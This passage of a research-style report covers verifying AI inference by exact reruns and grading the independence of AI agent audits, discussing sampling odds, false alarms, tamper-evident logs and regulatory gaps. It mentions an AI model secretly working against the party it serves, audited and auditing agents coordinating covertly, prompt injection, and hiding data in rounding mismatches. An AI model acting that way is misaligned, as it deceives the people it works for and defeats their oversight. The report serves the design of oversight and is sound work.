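The two replies in step 7 have to match exactly, even though chips round numbers differently. If the auditor allowed small mismatches, the audited party could hide information in them.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these rounding differences are predictable. Repeated runs on NVIDIA chips with standard software gave bit-for-bit identical results when the type of chip, model, software, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together stayed the same. The only exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of these conditions, only the number of requests processed together keeps changing in normal service, so the audited party would have to record one extra number at each step.

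He also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. For a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced results from four types of NVIDIA chip, and in one test it matched all 71 million intermediate values. An auditor could therefore rerun a request without owning or trusting the type of chip that first handled it.

Measuring electricity use can't replace checking that the declared work ran, though it would be cheaper. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes a tamper-proof meter, and its method still needs that check done separately.

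The auditor can rerun only a small sample of requests. If a share *p* of all requests break the rules and the auditor checks *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one request in a thousand breaks the rules, an auditor who checks 3,000 requests has a 95 percent chance of catching a violation. The total number of requests doesn't matter, as long as it is much larger than the sample. By Cankaya's estimates, rerunning 3,200 average-length requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time would take at least 30 server processors.

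The guarantee applies only to the share of bad requests, so their number can still be large. Cankaya's example data centre has 200,000 AI chips and handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 clean checks could still miss 17 million violations. The checks are good enough to detect large-scale cheating but not to find one dangerous request.

Cankaya relies on deterrence to make up for this. He assumes that a government would want to hide any cheating, so it will obey the rules if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, outweighs the gain. That chance grows over time. If one request in ten thousand breaks the rules, 3,000 checks a day have a 26 percent chance of catching a violation in one day and a 95 percent chance over ten days.

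### What does a failed check mean?

These figures assume that every alarm is real. But a check can fail because the audited party cheated, its hardware made an error, or the auditor's equipment or software made one. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. He would count missing traffic, or traffic that doesn't match its hash, as an outright failure by the audited party, but stray radiation can also cause a mismatch by flipping a bit in memory.

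If the auditor dismisses such failures as malfunctions, a cheater can pass off violations as malfunctions too. But the agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every failure as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken American confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

False alarms are a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 requests a day, one of which breaks the rules, using a test that catches every violation but also flags 1 percent of innocent requests. The auditor gets about 101 alarms a day, and about 100 of them are false. Any single alarm is therefore about 99 percent likely to be false.

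A second check would help if it made different mistakes. If it also had a 1 percent false alarm rate but its errors were independent of the first check's, the two checks would both flag only about one innocent request a day (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01), and half of the remaining alarms would be real. If the correlation between their errors were 0.4, similar to that between the AI judges in Kohli's panel, they would both flag about 0.4 percent of innocent requests (0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.0099, using the earlier formula). That is about 41 false alarms a day for each real violation. Three evaluation computers built by three countries would have this problem if they all used similar AI models to screen requests.

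The false alarm rate will probably depend heavily on the rule being checked. An exact rerun can show whether the data centre ran an approved model. Deciding whether a chemistry question was part of a weapons project takes judgement, and Cankaya expects AI inspectors to help. An agreement could reasonably treat a failed rerun as much stronger evidence than an inspector's suspicion.

Routine hardware failures also make auditing harder, because investigating every reply they interrupt would take up most of an auditor's time. Based on failures during one of Meta's training runs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

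Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms before using it, and to agree on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage until they can tell an error from cheating. He doesn't specify the procedure. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that a neutral third party's computer could assess how serious a failure is, or a team of people could visit. Visits might be practical for one case a month but not for a hundred a day.

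### What exists, and what critics doubt

Many of the components already exist. Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built a fast device that cleans packet labels, though its users have to trust its maker. Cankaya also has working software for his reruns and his imitation of NVIDIA chips.

The complete system has not been built. Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* estimates that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would need about 400 billion bits per second, roughly ten thousand times as much. Network hardware costing a few thousand dollars can already handle twice the required rate, so the gap is less serious than it looks. A small team of engineers might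 be able to build a demonstration gateway in a few months. The evaluation environment would be harder to secure, since it has to run complex programs on the audited party's most valuable secrets.

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but he has not shown that the design meets these targets. Shielding could be a bottleneck, because manufacturers still assemble and test the best power-line filters mostly by hand.

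In a comment on the version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* posted for public comment, one critic called exact reruns across a fleet of machines a "re-engineering nightmare". The critic argued that closed software and constant updates would keep breaking the reruns, and that the cost would drive work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that exact repetition is already normal when models answer requests, and the critic conceded this. Cankaya's experiments support his reply, and his method avoids the 20 percent loss of speed in one earlier approach, which forced results to stay the same regardless of how many requests the chips processed together.

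The critic didn't concede the point for training, where each step depends on the one before. Gensyn's experiment showed that auditors can replay single training steps of a small model, but only with software written for the purpose. Training also sends far more data between chips. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap misses traffic at lower levels of the network. Taps around a few hundred chips would be enough to monitor a chatbot, but a training run might need a boundary around the whole data centre, or taps on much busier cables. Cankaya suggests starting with models in use and testing newly trained models afterwards.

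Another commenter pointed out that a government could build a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. Cankaya agrees this is very important but leaves it out of the design because he considers it more a political problem than a technical one. The auditor would need some other way to track chips, such as sales records.

The design also assumes that only governments and companies might cheat. A commenter asked what would happen if the audited party obeyed the rules but its AI model was secretly working against it. Penalties might not deter such a model. A rerun would reproduce a harmful reply exactly and confirm that the declared model had written it, so only the screening for banned uses could flag it.

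## A proposal to grade independence on three scales

If evaluation computers from three countries all ran similar AI models, they would be independent in ownership but not in software. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander, two computer scientists at Keele University in England, proposed giving every audit three scores for independence instead of a single yes-or-no label.

The protocol is meant for audits of AI agents, which hold passwords, use tools and act between human reviews. It also covers audits performed by AI agents. If a company uses one model to check invoices drafted by another model of the same family, the check gets the lowest score for shared software.

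### What each score means

Ghanem and Al-Bander call the scales principal, substrate and evidence independence. The table uses plainer names.

| Score | Control: who runs or pays the auditor? | Components: what does the auditor share with the audited system? | Evidence: who could falsify the records unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited agent or its operators, who review their own work | The same model version, instructions, safety filters, tools and host | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
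| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but the same tools, safety filters or host | The operator, host or provider that controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service. The model family, vendor and tools all differ | Only someone who fabricates a record before it enters the log, since outside witnesses would expose later changes |
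| 3 | A separate organisation that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI model or other trained component. The auditor gets its data by a separate route, and others can verify what each side runs | Only someone who breaks the sealed hardware that produced the records |

The control scale corresponds roughly to independence of incentives. It covers who manages, hires and pays the auditor, so it leaves out some of the ties that worried critics of embedded assessors. For example, an auditor with a pending job offer from the audited company could still score 3. METR's reviews of Anthropic fall somewhere between 2 and 3, because Anthropic paid METR no fee but METR had no enforceable right of access.

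The component scale corresponds to independence of code. It also counts a shared host (the computer or cloud service that both systems run on), which affects independence of position too. The evidence scale covers another part of independence of position, which is whether anyone could falsify the records without the auditor noticing.

A person who repeats a check shares none of the listed components with an AI system, so the check scores 3 for components. A simple script can also score 3, unless it reads its data through the same software as the audited agent. If that software cuts long files short, both the agent and the script will miss the rest.

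When a developer won't disclose its system's components, the auditor scores at most 1 for components, because an undisclosed component might be a shared one. This rule is strict, but Kim and colleagues found near-identical errors in two models with no known link, which is some reason for caution. The disclosure also has to describe what is actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety filters that silently failed to load most of its rules.

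The evidence score is the lowest score of any record that the conclusion depends on. If an auditor relies on nine hundred well-protected records and one ordinary log, the evidence scores 1.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone seeking an undeserved good report needs to defeat the audit on only one scale. A captured auditor will sign any report, an auditor that shares components with the system it audits will tend to miss the same faults, and falsified records can support any conclusion. Whatever the grade, a named person must sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

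### How outside witnesses protect a log

The step from 1 to 2 on the evidence scale requires a log that its operator can't quietly rewrite. Certificate transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, already works this way. For an AI agent, the method is roughly as follows:

1. The agent's software signs a record of each action and adds it to the log, which stores a hash of the record.
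2. The log combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash remains. This is called the root.
3. At regular intervals, the operator sends the current root to outside witnesses, who keep it.

Changing one record changes its hash, and therefore every hash above it, including the root. If an operator deletes the line showing that an agent ignored a suspicious invoice, the log will no longer match the root that the witnesses hold. The witnesses can't read the log, because they receive only hashes.

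An auditor can check one record without the whole log. The operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor uses these hashes to recompute the root. For a log of a million records, that takes about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains yesterday's log unchanged. Witnesses can compare roots, which would expose an operator who showed different logs to different people.

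The operator can still alter anything recorded since the last root was sent out, or enter a false record in the log. To close this gap, a score of 3 requires an enclave to produce the records and attest to the software that wrote them. In principle, a cryptographic proof of the computation could do the same. Neither a witness nor an attestation would expose an attacker who had broken the enclave.

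### Why more auditors of the same kind may not help

To justify the component scale, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering. Engineers who install backup pumps want to know what share of failures has a common cause that would stop all the pumps at once. They call this share the beta factor.

Let γ be the probability that a shared component makes every reviewer miss a fault. When that doesn't happen, each reviewer misses the fault for its own reasons with probability q, independently of the others. A single reviewer then misses a fault with probability:

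γ + (1 − γ)q

For k reviewers of the same kind, the probability that all of them miss it is:

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

The second term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but the first term stays the same. A hundred reviewers of the same kind will still miss a fault with probability at least γ.

The paper's best-known figure comes from an internal audit team that checks an AI agent with a second agent from the same model family. Suppose each agent misses 10 percent of faults, and 90 percent of those misses have a shared cause. Then γ is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Since a single agent's total miss rate is 0.10, q must be (0.10 − 0.09)/0.91, or about 0.011. The probability that both agents miss a fault is:

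0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² ≈ 0.0901

The audit is useful only for the faults that the first agent missed. The second agent misses 0.0901/0.10, or 90.1 percent, of those, so it catches 9.9 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an internal team a 0.6 chance of reporting what the agent found, so the audit catches and reports 9.9 × 0.6 = 5.9 percent of the faults the first agent missed. If the two agents' misses were independent, the figure would be 54 percent.

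For component scores of 1, 2 and 3, the assumed share of misses with a common cause falls to 70, 46 and 5 percent. At those shares, the auditor catches 29.0, 50.9 and 85.9 percent of the faults that the audited agent missed. The 46 percent comes from Kohli's panel of AI judges. The 5 percent is the top of the range that an engineering safety standard gives for electronics of deliberately different designs. The audit with a score of 3 combines models from several vendors with a fixed check, but nobody has measured whether such a combination performs that well.

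### Eight ways to audit a purchasing agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to an agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and flags mismatches. They consider four classes of fault: prompt injection, duplicate invoices, altered logs, and covert coordination between the audited agent and the auditing agent. Other researchers have shown that AI agents can coordinate covertly.

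In the model, an audit can find the first two kinds of fault only if its evidence scores at least 1, and the other two only if its evidence scores at least 2. The chance that an auditor reports what it finds is 0, 0.6, 0.9 or 1, depending on its control score. The table shows the share of the agent's missed faults that each audit would catch and report, on average and for the kind of fault it handles worst. The worst case matters most if an attacker can choose which fault to exploit.

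| Audit | Control, components, evidence | Overall grade | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different code, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
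| Internal team, different code, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, another vendor's model, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, different code, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different code, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

The internal team with different code and attested records reaches 51.6 percent in the worst case, compared with 8.9 percent for the outside firm that uses the audited party's model family. The outside firm is more likely to report a fault it finds, but it finds far fewer.

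This comparison doesn't depend much on how honest the internal team is. The team's software catches 85.9 percent of the missed faults, so the team would still do better than the outside firm if it reported more than about one finding in ten. The assumption about the software matters more. If the internal team's models shared as many misses as the models on Kohli's panel, the team's worst case would fall from 51.6 to 30.6 percent, which is still more than three times the outside firm's figure.

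Outside control still helps once the software and evidence are good. Replacing the internal team with an outside firm raises the worst case from 51.6 to 77.3 percent, and having a regulator appoint and pay the auditor raises it to 85.9 percent. A company that can make only one change would do better to stop auditing its agent with a model from the same family than to hire an outside firm.

### The numbers are assumptions

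Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these detection rates from inputs they chose, and nobody has measured any of them in a real audit. They also ran 200,000 simulated draws for each entry, but the draws came from the same formulas, so they only check that the code works. The 5.9 percent figure ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent when the shared portion of misses varies from 80 to 95 percent and the internal team's chance of reporting varies from 0.4 to 0.8.

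The 0.9 chance that an outside firm paid by the audited party reports a fault it has found also looks too high given the evidence from Gujarat. Under the old rules, auditors there reported about a third as many violations as the rechecks found. Some of those auditors probably never took the measurements, so this ratio doesn't isolate the chance of reporting a known fault. But if outside firms reported a third of what their software caught, the 77.3 percent in the table would fall to about 29 percent.

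The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find. A real internal team might check fifty invoices by hand, and the 5.9 percent wouldn't include what it found. The model doesn't count false alarms either, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would get a perfect detection rate. To address this, the protocol calls for auditors to publish their false alarm rate alongside their detection rate whenever someone has measured both.

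Taiko Toeda, of the Tokyo company MOBIUS, reproduced the calculations and objected to how the paper used γ. Ghanem and Al-Bander had calculated a γ of about 4.6 percent using a 10 percent miss rate and the correlation from Kohli's panel. Toeda pointed out that the same two figures are consistent with any γ from zero to 4.6 percent.

Reviewers can make correlated mistakes even if no fault defeats all of them. As Eckhardt and Lee explained, some inputs may simply be harder than others. Ghanem and Al-Bander's revised paper compares the two explanations using the same miss rate and correlation:

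| Reviewers | All miss, if a shared component causes the correlation | All miss, if faults vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Under the second explanation, adding reviewers keeps helping. Data on pairs can't show which explanation is right, because both give the same results for one and two reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and now call 4.6 percent an upper bound. A floor above zero is still plausible for prompt injection, since one attack may work on a whole model family, but how high it would be is unknown.

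The model errs in the opposite direction for reviewers with nothing in common, because it is based on the assumption that they fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that this assumption can be wrong. A component score of 3 therefore rules out one source of shared mistakes, but not all of them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose an experiment to replace the assumptions with measurements. Researchers would plant known faults in test agents, have auditors with component scores from 0 to 3 look for them, and include panels of at least three similar auditors. This would show whether a higher score means fewer shared misses.

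### When the lowest score misleads

Even if every assumption is right, the overall grade can rank audits in the wrong order. In the table of audits, the regulator's auditor with ordinary logs gets a grade of 1, and the outside firm with the same model family gets 0. But the regulator's auditor can't detect altered logs or covert coordination, so its worst case is 0 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for the outside firm. The internal team with different code also gets a 1, but it does better in the worst case than an outside firm that scores 2 on every scale.

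The three scores have 64 possible combinations. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared every pair with different overall grades. The audit with the higher grade had the better worst case in 70.5 percent of pairs, the same worst case in 24.2 percent, and a worse one in 5.4 percent. Almost all the ties were between audits that both scored zero.

This happens because using the lowest score treats the numbers on all three scales as interchangeable, but a step on one scale doesn't have the same effect as a step on another. Moving from 1 to 2 for control raises the assumed chance of reporting by half, while moving from 0 to 3 for components makes the auditor almost nine times as likely to catch a fault.

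Averaging the scores would be worse than taking the lowest. The average was higher than an audit's worst case warranted in 92.2 percent of combinations, compared with 26.6 percent for the lowest score. Multiplying the scores ranked audits slightly better than taking the lowest, but a reader couldn't tell from the product which scale was weak. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest score as a summary and require auditors to publish all three scores.

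The same weakness affects the minimum scores they suggest for different levels of risk. A low-risk system would need a 1 on control, components and evidence, a high-risk system would need a 2 on all three, and a safety-critical system would need a 3 on control, a 2 on components and a 3 on evidence. An audit that just meets the safety-critical minimum has a worst case of 50.9 percent, while one that scores 2 on control, 3 on components and 2 on evidence would fail that minimum but reach 77.3 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander call these minimums placeholders, and a regulator shouldn't adopt them until someone has measured how much difference each step on the scales makes.

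### Saying what a record covers

A record that cannot be falsified may still cover only part of what the auditor needs. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a company that records fingerprints (hashes) of web pages, found this when he applied the protocol to the company's service. Certisyn had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of those bytes is genuine, and witnesses could protect it, but it provides no evidence about the rest of the page.

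Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's revised protocol, each important record should therefore come with a declaration of scope. The declaration states whether the observation finished, what population the record came from, and what was left out and why. Without one, an auditor can use the record only for conclusions about the part observed. The final report gives the share of important records that have one.

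The proposal leaves scope out of the evidence score because the two can vary separately. For example, a log can be complete but easy to alter, or incomplete even though it comes from a secure enclave.

Declaring scope would help with the completeness problem but wouldn't solve it. In a declaration, Anthropic would have stated that the 141,000 transcripts it searched for break-ins were those in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Readers could then have asked how it knew. But Anthropic didn't know that it had left out any transcripts, so it couldn't have declared them as exclusions, and an auditor would still have needed something else to check the list against.

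Certisyn gave its service a score of 2 for both control and evidence. Hillier acknowledged that this grading would itself score 0 for control, because the company had graded itself.

### The EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42006 and the UK toolkit

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or education, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on its final vote. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

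Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) checks its own compliance for most stand-alone high-risk systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander give this a control score of 1. That may be too high. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider examines its own documents and quality system but doesn't need a separate team to do it, and the score should be 0 if the people who built the system also check it.

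Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved for the purpose. Ghanem and Al-Bander give this assessment a 3 for control. A 2 fits better because Article 43, as worded before the Omnibus amended it, lets the provider "choose any of the notified bodies", which allows the kind of auditor shopping seen in Gujarat. The provider doesn't have this choice if the system is meant for the police, for immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, because a public authority then does the assessment itself.

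The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors, and of other operators with an economic interest in the system. Its staff can't help develop or market high-risk AI, and the body can't offer consultancy that might compromise its judgement. But these rules don't require the body to use different software from the provider. The article even allows the body to use an AI system it has assessed if its operations need that system.

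The act's rules on evidence are no stricter. *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The article does not require logs to reveal later changes, so a provider could comply with a log that it can rewrite, which scores 1 for evidence.

ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it covers the certifier's impartiality but has no rules on shared components or on whether anyone could have altered the evidence. New York's bias audit law has the same gaps. Human audit firms don't seem to be watching for these problems either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest UK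 firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality.

The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on September 8, 2026, helps public bodies assess the AI systems they build or buy. It suggests adversarial testing by outside experts "independent from the AI project team", and evaluations run by separate teams to counter "implicit biases, groupthink and sunk cost fallacy". A separate team can help with groupthink among people, but if it grades the system with the same AI model, the model's blind spots will remain.

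The toolkit's method of scoring risk could hide a test's lack of independence. A team rates a risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Suppose a benefits office rates both at 4, for a score of 16. It then hires outside testers, who find little wrong, and lowers the likelihood to 2, which halves the score to 8. If the testers used the same model family as the system they were testing, the office has much less reason to lower the score. Ghanem and Al-Bander want teams to write the three independence scores next to each such test, so that whoever approves the system can see how much to trust the result.

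The toolkit also recommends keeping logs and preserving material for legal review, but again includes no question about whether the operator could alter them. It does include a question about whether teams verify training data sets with a cryptographic hash before use. Adding the same question for logs, and sending the hashes to someone outside the project, would be a small change that could raise the evidence score from 1 to 2.
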